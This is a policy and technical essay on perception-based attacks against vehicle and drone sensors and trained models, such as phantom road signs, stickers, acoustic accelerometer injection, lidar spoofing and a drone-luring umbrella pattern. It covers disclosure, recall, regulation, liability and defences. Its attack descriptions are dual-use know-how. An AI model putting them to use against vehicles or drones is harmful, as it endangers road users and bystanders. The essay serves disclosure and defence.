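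Companies gave more definite answers when researchers had tested their products. In 2019, the security company McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about its attack on Mobileye's camera system 90 days before publishing. More than 40 million vehicles, including older Teslas, used the system. Both companies were grateful, but neither announced plans to fix the existing system. Mobileye said newer versions dealt with the problem, which suggests the older behaviour was avoidable.

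Tesla was more dismissive of the Tencent researchers who used stickers to send one of its cars into the wrong lane. Their report also covered remote control of the steering. FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* quotes a Tesla spokesperson as saying that the problems had either been fixed by the company or depended on someone artificially changing the car's surroundings. The stickers are clearly a change to the surroundings, though a software flaw could be among the problems Tesla had fixed.

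Recent papers report less about manufacturers' replies. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an umbrella printed with a pattern that draws in a drone programmed to follow the person holding it. The pattern makes the drone's tracking software behave as if the person were farther away, so the drone flies closer. The researchers told both affected manufacturers before making any of the work public. Their university later identified the manufacturers as DJI and HoverAir (UC Irvine, 2026), but neither the paper nor the university reports a reply.

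| Research | Companies told | Replies reported | Content of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee's attack on Mobileye's camera | 2 | 2 | Grateful, with no plans to fix the existing system |
| Sato and colleagues' road patches | 13 | 10 | Had started investigating |
| Cao and colleagues' traffic cone | 31 | 19 | Most were still investigating |
| Infrared attack on traffic signs | 5 | None | Not reported |
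| *FlyTrap* umbrella | 2 | None | Not reported |

In the two large efforts, companies answered 29 of 44 reports. That is a good response rate for unsolicited reports about other companies' software, but a reply shows only interest. Neither project page mentions a company that confirmed the flaw in its own product or fixed it. Some may have done so privately, and some may have found that their cars resisted the attack, but outsiders can't tell which.

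The missing replies in the later papers are an even bigger gap. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, reports that the researchers informed "the relevant companies" without saying how many. Wang and colleagues told the makers of all four commercial cars in their traffic-sign tests, including the maker of the one that the stickers fooled. Such statements show that the researchers behaved responsibly, but not whether disclosure made anyone safer. Researchers could make the evidence much better by publishing how many companies they told, how many replied and how many confirmed the flaw, even if they can't name them.

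### When a supplier refuses the label

Some suppliers reply that there is no vulnerability, as Mobileye reportedly did about the phantom road signs. A supplier that is the numbering authority for its own products has the first say on whether to assign a CVE ID, which the CVE Program calls the right of first refusal. The next step after a refusal depends on whether the flaw is already public.

The decision about a public flaw passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of numbering authorities, if the supplier refuses to assign an identifier, does not respond within 72 hours, or has announced in advance that it will not assign identifiers for such flaws. If the Root decides that a vulnerability exists, it must direct another authority to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. The process should therefore take no more than six days if the Root learns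 about the refusal immediately.

The rules for an unpublished flaw distinguish between two kinds of refusal:

- If the supplier decides that no vulnerability exists, the researcher has to use the programme's dispute process.
- If the supplier accepts the vulnerability but will not assign an identifier, no dispute is necessary. A requester that is itself a suitable numbering authority may assign one, or may ask an authority of last resort to assign it and publish the record.

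The rule for unpublished flaws has no 72-hour limit and does not mention suppliers that never answer. Another rule requires authorities to respond "in a timely manner", and the programme has a separate policy for inactive authorities, but a researcher could still wait a long time.

These rules encourage researchers to publish immediately, because doing so gets them a decision within days, whereas keeping the flaw private to protect the public may lead to an open-ended dispute. Starting the 72-hour clock is a poor reason to expose drivers to an attack. It is better to agree a publication date with the supplier and begin the dispute well before it. If the dispute is still unresolved on that date, the flaw becomes public and the faster procedure applies.

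Anyone may dispute a decision, including a supplier that objects to another authority's record. The parties should first try to settle the matter. If they can't, an authority can mark the record as "disputed" and must explain why in the record. This process suits perception-based attacks fairly well. A record for a phantom stop sign could describe the car's behaviour and include the manufacturer's view that the driver was responsible. Readers could then judge both arguments.

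### What bounty programmes leave out

A bounty programme's exclusions determine which reports it accepts, not whether a flaw is a vulnerability. Tesla told Feldman and colleagues that adversarial changes to the environment were outside the scope of its programme, but that exclusion does not change how the car responds to them. A company may have good reasons for such a limit. Anyone with a printer can produce endless variations of a misleading sign, and a company that paid for each one could spend a lot of money without learning much.

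ASRG excludes physical attacks that require disassembly, but this does not rule out attacks that use a projector or a printed sign. ASRG also covers connected vehicles and embedded systems in general, so a researcher has a reasonable case for sending it a perception-based attack that a manufacturer's own programme rejects. However, its list does not specifically mention sensors or trained models, so it would be sensible to ask before sending a full report.

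Researchers should also check whether a bounty programme's terms restrict publication. Under the CVE rules, a supplier that is a numbering authority must let researchers request an identifier without agreeing to terms that would prevent the assignment or publication of a record. If it does not, it effectively gives up its right of first refusal, and the researcher may ask another authority. A supplier therefore cannot keep a flaw off the CVE list by accepting reports only under a confidentiality agreement.

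### Whether to publish before there is a fix

The strongest reason to publish an unfixable flaw is that the people at risk may be able to protect themselves. In *Securing AI*, a Georgetown University policy brief, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) argued that disclosure had focused too much on suppliers, who often could not completely patch a trained model. In one competition to make image recognition more robust, the winning model's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and attackers could still fool it more than half of the time. Lohn and Hoffman concluded that disclosures should emphasize mitigations more and inform users directly, much as users of unsupported software need to know its risks.

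They contrasted this with the British government's policy on software that is "vulnerable-by-design". The government does not disclose flaws in such software because it holds that fixing one brings no security benefit. The policy makes some sense if a patch is the only possible response, but less for a drone, because the owner can switch off the tracking feature.

Some users can do more than others to protect themselves. A company that operates driverless taxis can avoid a road, add a sensor or slow its cars down. A private driver can do little except switch off the feature or watch more carefully, and watching may not be enough. In Sato and colleagues' tests, the road patch took less than 0.91 seconds on average to succeed, whereas drivers need about 2.5 seconds to react. A warning would help only drivers who took over before they reached the patch. Most people would not know to do this.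 When the researchers showed people the driver's view from about seven metres away, fewer than 25% chose to take over.

The case for withholding depends on how easily someone could copy the attack. A lidar attack may need precisely timed laser equipment, so most people couldn't carry it out just from reading about it. For a printed pattern, an attacker may need only the published image. The *FlyTrap* researchers had no access to the software in the three commercial drones they tested, but one of their umbrella patterns worked on all three. In ten flights per drone, it drew a DJI Mini 4 Pro within range of a net gun six times, and caused crashes in six flights with a DJI Neo and eight with a HoverAir X1.

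Lohn and Hoffman thought that publishing working attacks on trained models was less risky than publishing ordinary exploits, because such attacks often failed outside the laboratory. The printed patches that failed on most commercial cars support this view, but the umbrella is a clear exception. A researcher should therefore test an attack on products it was not designed for before deciding how much to publish. The case for keeping a pattern private gets stronger as the number of products it fools increases.

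It is also not always obvious who the attacker is. UC Irvine points out that criminals could use the umbrella to escape police drones, and people being stalked could use it to bring down a drone that is harassing them. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, accepted that the vulnerability was serious but thought this ambiguity made it harder to say who benefits from publication.

Researchers can publish some details of an attack and withhold others. In their survey of how sensor errors spread through a vehicle, Zhang and colleagues released their diagrams and the code for their demonstrations on recorded data, but withheld details that would make physical attacks easier to reproduce. For a printed pattern, researchers could similarly publish the principle, the test results and the precautions, and give the print-ready file only to suppliers and other researchers who can test defences. Suppliers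 need the file because, as Lohn and Hoffman note, a company may have to try the attack on its own product to learn whether it is vulnerable.

Sharing material with other researchers can lead to better defences. *MirrorGuard* (2026) describes a defence against a published attack that uses mirrors to mislead lidar. The researchers who developed the attack shared their original recordings, so the defence's developers could test it on real attack data without repeating the attack on a road. If the attack had been kept secret, the developers would have had to rediscover it before they could defend against it.

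Withholding the names of affected products can leave their owners worse off. *Banshee* (2026) describes how sound can make a camera drone follow the wrong target. The researchers kept the affected products anonymous and promised full details only after mitigations were available. This makes it harder for attackers to choose which drones to attack, but owners also cannot tell whether theirs is affected. If no mitigation ever arrives, they may never find out. Researchers who make such a promise should also set a date for naming the products with or without a mitigation, even if they still withhold the sound.

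## Deciding who is responsible

Companies can agree that an attack works and still disagree about who should stop it. Analog Devices was one of the makers that had already confirmed the accelerometer flaws when ICS-CERT issued its 2017 alert. The company's later advisory, dated 23 May 2017 on its *Product Security Response* page, left most of the prevention to the companies that build its chips into their products.

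### Analog Devices' answer

According to Analog Devices, sound mainly affects the circuit board, and the chip then measures the board's vibration. The board bends between the points where screws hold it, and the bending increases steeply with the distance between them:

deflection ∝ (distance between mounting points)⁴

Halving the distance therefore cuts the deflection to a sixteenth. Even a tiny deflection matters at high frequencies, because the acceleration also depends on how fast the board vibrates:

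peak acceleration = deflection × (2π × frequency)²

A board vibrating at 5 kHz reaches an acceleration of about 1 g when it moves by only 10 nanometres. The company therefore advised its customers to move the mounting points closer together, stiffen the board, add damping material and keep loudspeakers away from the chip. It wrote that rejecting vibrations far outside the chip's range "should be managed at a system application level". It added that its chips already had low-pass and anti-aliasing filters, and that poor mounting might explain the researchers' results.

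In a statement published by ICS-CERT, InvenSense similarly told the designers of host devices to deal with deliberate interference through their own designs and their choice of sensor. But it also said that successive generations of its sensors had become less sensitive to vibration, which implies that the chip maker can also help reduce the problem.

The experiments support part of Analog Devices' answer. An InvenSense chip that Trippel and colleagues tested resonated at 5.1 kHz alone and at nearly the same frequency, 5.25 to 5.55 kHz, inside two phones, but one of the phones greatly weakened the effect. The chip largely determines which tone is dangerous, while the housing affects how much of the sound reaches it. The phone maker also chose to put a loudspeaker near the accelerometer, which made it possible to attack the phone with a music file played through its own speaker.

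Analog Devices' argument is weaker on filtering. Trippel and colleagues explain that a digital accelerometer typically contains both the filter and the converter, so a company that buys one can't put a better filter between them. They tested six Analog Devices models, and all six had the filter flaw that allows output biasing. Five were digital, including the ADXL345, which gave a false reading of 7.9 g, the largest in the study. The argument fits the sixth model, the ADXL337, much better. It was analog, so the company that built it into a device chose the converter and could add a filter before it.

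The company also expected a very strong vibration to push the chip beyond its range, which the device could detect. Such detection would not have stopped the attack on the toy car, because the car's app responded to readings between 0 and 1 g, the same as a tilted phone produces.

The chip maker and the device maker share responsibility for this flaw, but not equally. The chip maker is mainly responsible for the filter and amplifier inside a digital chip. The device maker is responsible for the mounting, the loudspeaker and any decision to trust a single sensor. *Injected and Delivered* (2018), a later study of attacks on motion sensors, similarly recommends damping and filtering in both sensors and systems. Neither company should rely on a filter alone, since *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) cites work suggesting that low-pass filters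 are ineffective against this kind of attack.

An operator's responsibility depends on how much control it has. The owner of a fitness tracker cannot inspect its filter, but a robotaxi company can keep its whole fleet off a road. The attacker is to blame for a deliberate attack, but may be impossible to find or unable to pay. Punishing the attacker also does not fix the flaw in other products. The law therefore places separate duties on the companies involved, and only some of those duties depend on whether the flaw is classified as a "vulnerability".

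### Must the product be recalled?

In the United States, a manufacturer must recall a vehicle that has a safety-related defect, even if the vehicle meets every safety standard. Title 49 of the U.S. Code defines motor vehicle safety as protection against an "unreasonable risk of accidents" caused by a vehicle's design, construction or performance. The definition does not exclude accidents that an attacker helps to cause.

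In an enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) explained how it applied this law to automated safety technology. It can identify a defect from a significant number of failures in normal operation. A manufacturer could object that a doctored billboard is not normal operation, but NHTSA also considers software or electronics defective if the root cause is known, even if nothing has failed yet. A researcher who traces an attack to a missing check may therefore provide better evidence than one who only counts incidents of false braking.

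NHTSA must also show that the defect creates an unreasonable risk. Normally, it must show that more than a negligible number of crashes, injuries or deaths are likely. For a serious hazard, even an "exceedingly small" number can be enough. The agency gave fire and stalling as examples of hazards whose low frequency may matter less, and a car that stops in a traffic lane for a false sign resembles one that has stalled.

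The manufacturer's best defence is that nobody has attacked its cars and nobody is likely to. A precedent from conventional hacking weakens this defence. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee, although no criminal was known to have used the method. The precedent is limited because the company said it had found no defect and was acting out of caution. An attack over a mobile network can also reach many cars at once, whereas someone with a projector has to stand beside the road.

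Tesla's argument that drivers must pay attention is also weak under the bulletin. NHTSA wrote that a partly automated system may pose an unreasonable risk if it does not adequately account for foreseeable driver distraction. Both the vehicle maker and the equipment supplier must report safety-related defects, and the agency may treat a component defect as a vehicle defect. An accelerometer maker can't assume that only the car company has duties, particularly if it sells the chip for use in cars.

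In the bulletin, NHTSA stated that vulnerabilities in automated safety technology are safety-related defects when they pose an unreasonable risk, but it left detailed guidance on cybersecurity for later. "Vulnerabilities" may therefore have a broader meaning there than in security engineering. The bulletin is guidance and has no legal force of its own.

#### A recall without an attacker

Waymo's 2026 recall of 3,871 automated driving systems shows that a perception failure can be a defect even without an attack. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" freeway ramp closure signs in April and drove past them into construction zones. In May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed these failures to its software not recognising the construction zones, giving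 too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

The report describes 13 entries into construction zones and no collisions, but Waymo estimated that 100% of the systems had the defect. This is consistent with a design flaw, since every car running the software can make the same mistake. Waymo decided on the recall on 8 June, and all its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. Because Waymo owned every car, it also acted as the operator and restricted freeway driving before the new software was ready. A manufacturer cannot as easily restrict the use of cars it has sold to private drivers.

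It makes little difference to a recall which part of the sensing chain fails. Another Waymo recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), concerned cars that could detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. Perception had worked in those cases. The June recall did not end the problem on freeways. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reported that Waymo issued two recalls in November, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over manual traffic control. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488.

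NHTSA has also investigated natural conditions that blind cameras. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one by Electrek, describes an investigation of nine crashes, one of them fatal, that happened in glare, fog or airborne dust while Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software was in use. In July 2026, the agency asked Tesla for an internal document about radar that might show whether the company knew cameras alone were inadequate in such conditions. It also asked about 15 marketing statements. These requests are part of an investigation and not a finding of a defect, but they show that a company's own tests and advertising can become evidence about what it should have prevented.

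### Must the maker manage it as a cyber threat?

The US regulator, NHTSA, treats perception-based sensor attacks as a cybersecurity matter even though the attacker never enters the car's network. Its voluntary guidance, *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), has a section on "Sensor Vulnerability Risks" that recommends manufacturers consider satellite spoofing, altered road signs, jamming and spoofing of lidar and radar, blinded cameras, and false detections by trained models. For the road signs and false detections, it cites the McAfee and Tencent research on cars with Mobileye and Tesla systems.

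NHTSA also recommends that manufacturers give their suppliers clear cybersecurity expectations and document how they handle each vulnerability. A car company that follows this advice would tell an accelerometer supplier how much sound the chip must withstand. Without that requirement, the supplier can say the chip met its specification, and the car company can say it expected a reliable chip.

Europe's rules are binding but describe sensor attacks less clearly. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval, and the European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. The car manufacturer must assess the risks to each type of vehicle, protect against them, and monitor for new threats and vulnerabilities. It must also show how it manages risks from its suppliers. The approval authority therefore deals with the manufacturer, which must impose requirements on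 a chip maker by contract.

Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that the manufacturer must consider. Three entries concern sensors or the signals they receive:

- False messages, including satellite navigation messages. The listed protection is to check that a message is authentic and unaltered.
- Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors. The listed protection is security controls on systems with remote access.
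- Manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a sensor in the gearbox. The listed protection is to prevent and detect unauthorised access.

The magnet example is the best evidence that the regulation covers more than hacking in the usual sense, because a magnet changes a measurement without changing any software, just as sound does to an accelerometer. But the annex lists this example under physical manipulation of the vehicle, and it probably refers to people who tamper with their own cars, for instance to falsify the recorded speed or distance.

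None of the entries mentions a misleading road sign or a trained model, and the listed protections don't suit such attacks, since access controls don't stop light from entering a lens. Even so, a manufacturer could not easily defend treating phantoms as outside the regulation, because the risk assessment must also cover any other relevant risk, and the regulation defines a vulnerability broadly as a weakness that a threat can exploit. Dede and colleagues had also noted in their 2021 report that attacks on a car's AI may not require access to its internal systems.

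If the manufacturer's security team classifies a phantom as a vulnerability, the team has to monitor it, respond within a reasonable time, and include relevant findings in the reports the manufacturer sends to the approval authority at least once a year. If the team classifies it as a performance limitation, the safety team may still deal with it, but the security process may never record it.

### Must anyone report it?

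The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began to apply on 11 September 2026, well before most of its other requirements, which apply from 11 December 2027. They also cover products that were already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must:

- send an early warning within 24 hours
- send a fuller notification within 72 hours
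- send a final report within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available

The manufacturer reports to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A vulnerability is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in someone else's system without permission. The 24-hour reporting deadline therefore applies when a thief uses an attack to capture someone else's drone, but not when a researcher tests the same attack on their own.

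The deadline for the final report is hard to apply to a flaw that has no fix, because the 14-day period begins only when a measure is available. If advice to switch off a drone's tracking feature counts as a mitigating measure, the manufacturer can start the 14-day period by publishing that advice. Otherwise, the final report could be delayed indefinitely, although the two earlier deadlines would still apply.

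The Act excludes many of the machines in which a false measurement is most dangerous. It does not apply to vehicles covered by the EU's general vehicle-safety regulation, aviation products certified under EU aviation law, or medical devices covered by their own regulations, because the EU wanted to avoid regulating the same product twice. A car maker whose customers are attacked with phantoms therefore has no 24-hour reporting duty under this Act.

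Security cameras, many industrial robots and consumer drones without an aviation certificate remain covered. General-purpose accelerometers sold separately are probably covered too, because the Act includes hardware components that connect to other devices. A component designed specifically for cars may fall under the vehicle exclusion. A maker could therefore have different reporting duties for the same chip design, depending on the product it is sold for, even though the sound affects both versions in the same way.

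The word "vulnerability" matters more for this duty than for a recall, because a company that denies its product has a vulnerability can also deny that anyone has exploited it. This is risky, because the authorities apply the Act's broad definition, whatever the company calls the flaw.

### Must the model resist it?

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities to change how they behave. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A sticker that hides a stop sign fits this description closely, and a phantom fits it too if the attacker designed the image to mislead the model.

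The article also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in their surroundings, whether or not anyone caused them deliberately. An engineer therefore has to consider both glare and an attacker's lamp. This fits the joint analysis of safety and security that suits flaws like the one involving emergency lights. But the article applies only to AI systems, so it would not require a better filter in an ordinary accelerometer.

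Article 15 does not apply directly to cars or certified aircraft, which the Act lists separately as products with their own approval rules. When the European Commission writes new technical rules for AI safety components in those products, it must take the Act's requirements into account. There is therefore no date on which Article 15 itself becomes binding on cars, and car makers have to follow changes in vehicle-approval law instead.

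As adopted, the Act applied Article 15 directly to high-risk AI in several other products, including machinery and medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either schedule, makers of these products do not yet have to comply with the article as of December 2026. They may still have duties under existing product-safety rules, and a machine they design now may be on sale when the article applies.

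### Who pays?

Suppose a prankster's billboard makes a car stop suddenly, and the driver behind is injured. The prankster is liable if someone can identify them. The injured driver may prefer to claim against the car's manufacturer, which is easier to find and more likely to be able to pay.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers products sold earlier. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, which makes it easier to bring a claim over a trained model. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and a court must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements. The injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

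Under Article 13, the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability on the grounds that a third party helped to cause the harm. If the car was defective and the defect contributed to the crash, the injured driver can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which can then try to recover money from the prankster. The 1985 directive already had a similar rule. The new directive's introduction gives the example of a third party who exploits a product's cybersecurity vulnerability.

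The injured driver still has to prove that the car was defective, and calling the flaw a vulnerability does not automatically prove it. The court has to decide whether people are entitled to expect that a television beside the road cannot stop a car. The directive helps the driver by letting courts order a company to disclose evidence. Courts may also presume a defect if the company refuses, or in some cases if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the driver to prove one.

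The directive also bears on the dispute between Analog Devices and its customers. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, but has a defence if the defect comes from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's maker. The chip maker could point to the device maker's choice of filter for the analog ADXL337, but the defence would be much harder to use for a digital chip with an inadequate internal filter.

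A manufacturer may have another defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product, although EU countries can restrict this defence. The defence would be hard to use for accelerometers sold in 2027, ten years after Trippel and colleagues published their experiments. It might succeed if the attack was of a new kind that no researcher had foreseen.

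In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. Many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In an accelerometer case, the Murata chips that resisted sound would be useful evidence of an alternative, though the maker could argue that a larger chip was unsuitable for a phone. In a case about phantoms, the claimant might point to a detector that rejects them, and the manufacturer might reply that this detector would also reject real pedestrians.

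The attacker's role can also affect who is responsible. A US manufacturer may argue that a deliberate crime breaks the causal link between its design and the injury. This argument is weaker if the crime was foreseeable. Published demonstrations and NHTSA's 2022 list of sensor attacks make it harder to call such attacks unforeseeable.

Some states also divide compensation according to fault. Take an invented case with damages of 100,000 in either currency, in which a court considers the prankster 70% responsible and the manufacturer 30%:

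EU directive: 100,000 from the manufacturer

US state with strictly divided liability: 100,000 × 0.30 = 30,000 from the manufacturer

If nobody finds the prankster, the injured driver in that state bears the remaining 70,000. Other states would make the manufacturer pay the full amount, or would not let it share the blame with someone who caused the harm intentionally. The same attack can therefore cost the manufacturer very different amounts in different states.

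### Is the attacker a hacker?

In 2018, the law professor Ryan Calo and colleagues in law and computer science considered this question in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, using the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, as their test case. Some of the group had taken part in experiments that made a recognition model misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act was written with intruders in mind, and one part of it punishes people who access a computer without authorisation. This part is a poor fit for someone who puts stickers on a road sign, because that person does not log in to the car, take its data or get past any barrier. The Supreme Court did not improve the fit in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), where it compared authorisation to a gate that is either open or closed.

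Another part makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a program, information, code or command and so intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. "Damage" includes impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. A prosecutor could argue that a projector transmits information to a camera and corrupts the car's record of its surroundings. The defence could reply that the camera recorded the light accurately and that anyone may display a picture. The prosecutor's argument is stronger for a forged satellite signal or a false laser pulse, because the attacker creates it specifically for a receiver.

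Calo and colleagues saw dangers whether or not the law treats tricking a machine as hacking. If it does, a researcher who tests a recognition model could face prosecution, and so, in principle, could someone who wears make-up to confuse a surveillance camera. If it does not, the law may not cover some dangerous attacks, and companies may have less reason to protect their products. In 2022, the Justice Department reduced the risk to researchers by telling federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy does not stop private companies from suing researchers.

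British law depends less on access. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts "in relation to a computer" intended to impair its operation, which could include shining a misleading image at a car. A court would still have to decide whether displaying the image was an unauthorised act. Traffic law is simpler to apply in England and Wales. Section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it a crime to intentionally place something on or over a road, or interfere with a vehicle or traffic sign, without lawful authority or reasonable cause, if doing so would obviously be dangerous.

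This offence suits many perception-based attacks because it concerns the danger on the road, so a prosecutor would not need to show that the car's software had a vulnerability or that the attacker was a hacker. In their 2022 report on automated vehicles, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended a more serious offence for wrongful interference that kills or seriously injures someone. Similarly, US federal law makes it a crime to aim a laser pointer at an aircraft, whether or not the laser affects its electronics.

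Laws of this kind suit most roadside attacks better than a wider definition of hacking would, because they can punish a person who endangers traffic without making every misleading picture a computer crime. They should require intent or obvious danger, because an advertising agency that puts a stop sign in a burger advertisement should not be treated like an attacker who places one to cause a crash.

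### Which results depend on the label

| Question | Main rule | Does calling the flaw a vulnerability change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Must a US manufacturer recall the car? | Federal vehicle-safety law | No. The test is whether a defect creates an unreasonable risk |
| Must a car maker manage it as a cyber threat? | UN Regulation 155 | Yes. The security team must then monitor it and respond |
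| Must the maker report it within 24 hours? | Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, if a malicious actor has exploited it and the Act covers the product. Most cars are excluded |
| Must a trained model resist it? | AI Act, Article 15 | Slightly. The article already names adversarial inputs, but does not apply directly to cars |
| Must the manufacturer pay in the EU? | Product Liability Directive | Partly. The label can support a claim, but the product must also be less safe than people may expect |
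| Must the manufacturer pay in the US? | State product-liability law | Partly. It can help show that the risk was foreseeable, but many courts also require a better alternative design |
| Is the chip maker or the device maker responsible? | Contracts and product-liability law | No. It depends on whose design caused the flaw and what each company promised |
| Did the attacker commit a computer crime? | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | No. It depends on unauthorised access or a damaging transmission |
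| Did the attacker endanger traffic? | Road-traffic law | No. It depends on the act, the intent and the danger |

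## Fixing the problem and checking the fix

Once a company accepts that it must act, it has to choose where in the sensing chain to stop the attack. Changing the sensor keeps false data out of every later stage, but usually requires new parts. The company can often fix the software in products it has already sold by sending an update, but by the time a signal reaches the software, much of the evidence that distinguishes a true signal from a false one is gone.

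### Filters, damping and sampling

The direct fix for accelerometers that sound can mislead is a better filter and amplifier. If the accelerometer is digital, phones and drones already sold would need a new chip. A sharp filter also delays the signal and makes the reading oscillate briefly after a sudden movement. This matters in drones because some flight controllers run 400 times a second, according to Zhang and colleagues.

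Damping keeps the sound away from the chip. *Injected and Delivered* mentions cloth made of fine metal fibres, as well as structured materials that weaken sound near the resonant frequency. A device maker can add these to new products without waiting for the chip maker, but they take up space and add weight. Another idea is to build a second mass into the sensor and subtract its reading, but *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* cites work that found this ineffective against sound.

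Two cheaper defences change when the converter takes its samples. If each sample comes after a small random delay, the samples fall all over the sound wave instead of tracing a slow false movement. The other method takes two samples half a cycle of the tone apart and averages them. The tone's contributions are then equal and opposite:

sin(θ) + sin(θ + 180°) = 0

Half a cycle of a 2,000 Hz tone lasts 0.25 milliseconds. A real 10 Hz movement completes less than one degree of its cycle in that time, so averaging hardly changes it. Products already sold can receive either method in an update if their software controls the converter. *Injected and Delivered* warns that both can make the measurements less accurate, and neither stops an attack that has already shifted the signal in the amplifier.

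### Signals that prove their origin

A lidar can mark its pulses so that it recognises its own echoes. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) describes an early proposal to modulate the laser light with the output of an encryption circuit. Newer commercial lidars use a simpler method, randomised timing, but *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) reports that existing attacks could still succeed against it more than 35% of the time.

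A code based only on timing fails against a flood of pulses because some of the attacker's pulses will be the right interval apart by chance. The prototype chip in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* therefore sends pairs of pulses and randomises both the interval between them and their relative strength. If the lidar sends pulses with strengths of 5 and 3 and a thousandth of the light returns, the echoes have strengths of 0.005 and 0.003, so the ratio is still 5 to 3. The lidar rejects a pair that has the right interval but the wrong ratio.

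In the test, a flood of pulses made every measurement of a pedestrian 40 metres away fail without the code, while 73% succeeded with it. The researchers assumed that an attacker might know the design but could not predict the random values. They tested only a standard flood, indoors, and applied the strength check afterwards to recordings from two scans. The chip has not yet run that check live. An attacker who relayed the lidar's own pulses would copy the interval and ratio together, and the researchers acknowledge that this needs a separate defence. The defence they tested can't be added to lidars already sold because it needs a new chip and laser driver.

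*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* describes a different approach that recovers the true echo from among the attacker's pulses. A lidar records how the returning light varies over time, picks the strongest peak and normally discards the rest. The full record often still contains the true echo. Many lidars also fire several lasers at once. The attacker's beam is wide enough to reach all the receivers, so it leaves the same pattern in each, whereas the true echoes differ because each laser hits a different spot. A trained neural network called PULSAR-Net uses these differences to remove the attacker's pulses.

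In physical tests, the network recovered 92% of hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73% when it was moving. The researchers varied the timing of the attacker's pulses in simulation, but their physical tests used a known attack. On a high-end graphics card, the network processed about 32 frames a second, which is fast enough for driving. It needs the full light record, which the researchers obtained by developing a special lidar with a manufacturer. A car with an ordinary lidar would probably need a new sensor, or at least new firmware and much more computing power.

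Until satellites send authenticated signals that receivers can check, a vehicle can look for forged signals by comparing several receivers, each with its own antenna. Receivers with antennas two metres apart should calculate positions about two metres apart, but a forger with a single transmitter will tend to give both the same position. Normal position errors can be as large as the gap between the antennas, so practical systems compare the signals more precisely. Cameras have no equivalent of authentication, because light from a real pedestrian carries no signature.

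### Checking one sensor against another

Sensor fusion may help because it checks one sensor against another. If the camera detects a pedestrian and the lidar detects an empty road, the disagreement is a reason to doubt the camera. But the car still needs a rule for choosing which sensor to rely on, and each rule helps some attackers.

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of real pedestrians, independently of each other. If the car brakes only when both detect someone, an attacker has to fool both to create a phantom. But the car also misses more real people, and an attacker can hide a pedestrian by fooling either sensor:

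1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99% missed

If the car brakes when either sensor detects someone, it misses far fewer people, but an attacker can create a phantom by fooling just one:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% missed

A third sensor allows a majority vote, which would miss about 0.03% and force the attacker to fool two sensors for either purpose. This adds cost, and all three sensors must be able to detect the same thing. Radar can't read a speed limit, for example, and stickers on a real stop sign don't change the shape that lidar measures. Installing two of the same sensor is less useful. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that this protects against random faults but not against an attacker who knows that type of sensor.

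Real fusion software usually combines the sensors with learned weights instead of a simple vote, so one sensor can dominate. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five camera-radar systems. They applied eight kinds of disturbance to recorded camera images and three to radar data, but never disturbed both at once. Moderate camera disturbances severely harmed object detection and distance estimates, even though the radar data was correct. The radar disturbances did less damage, which the researchers attribute partly to the systems' dependence on detailed camera images.

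A second camera may not help either. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers put a scratched glass cover over one lens of a commercial stereo camera and a clean one over the other. The depth estimate was still wrong, because stereo depth depends on both pictures.

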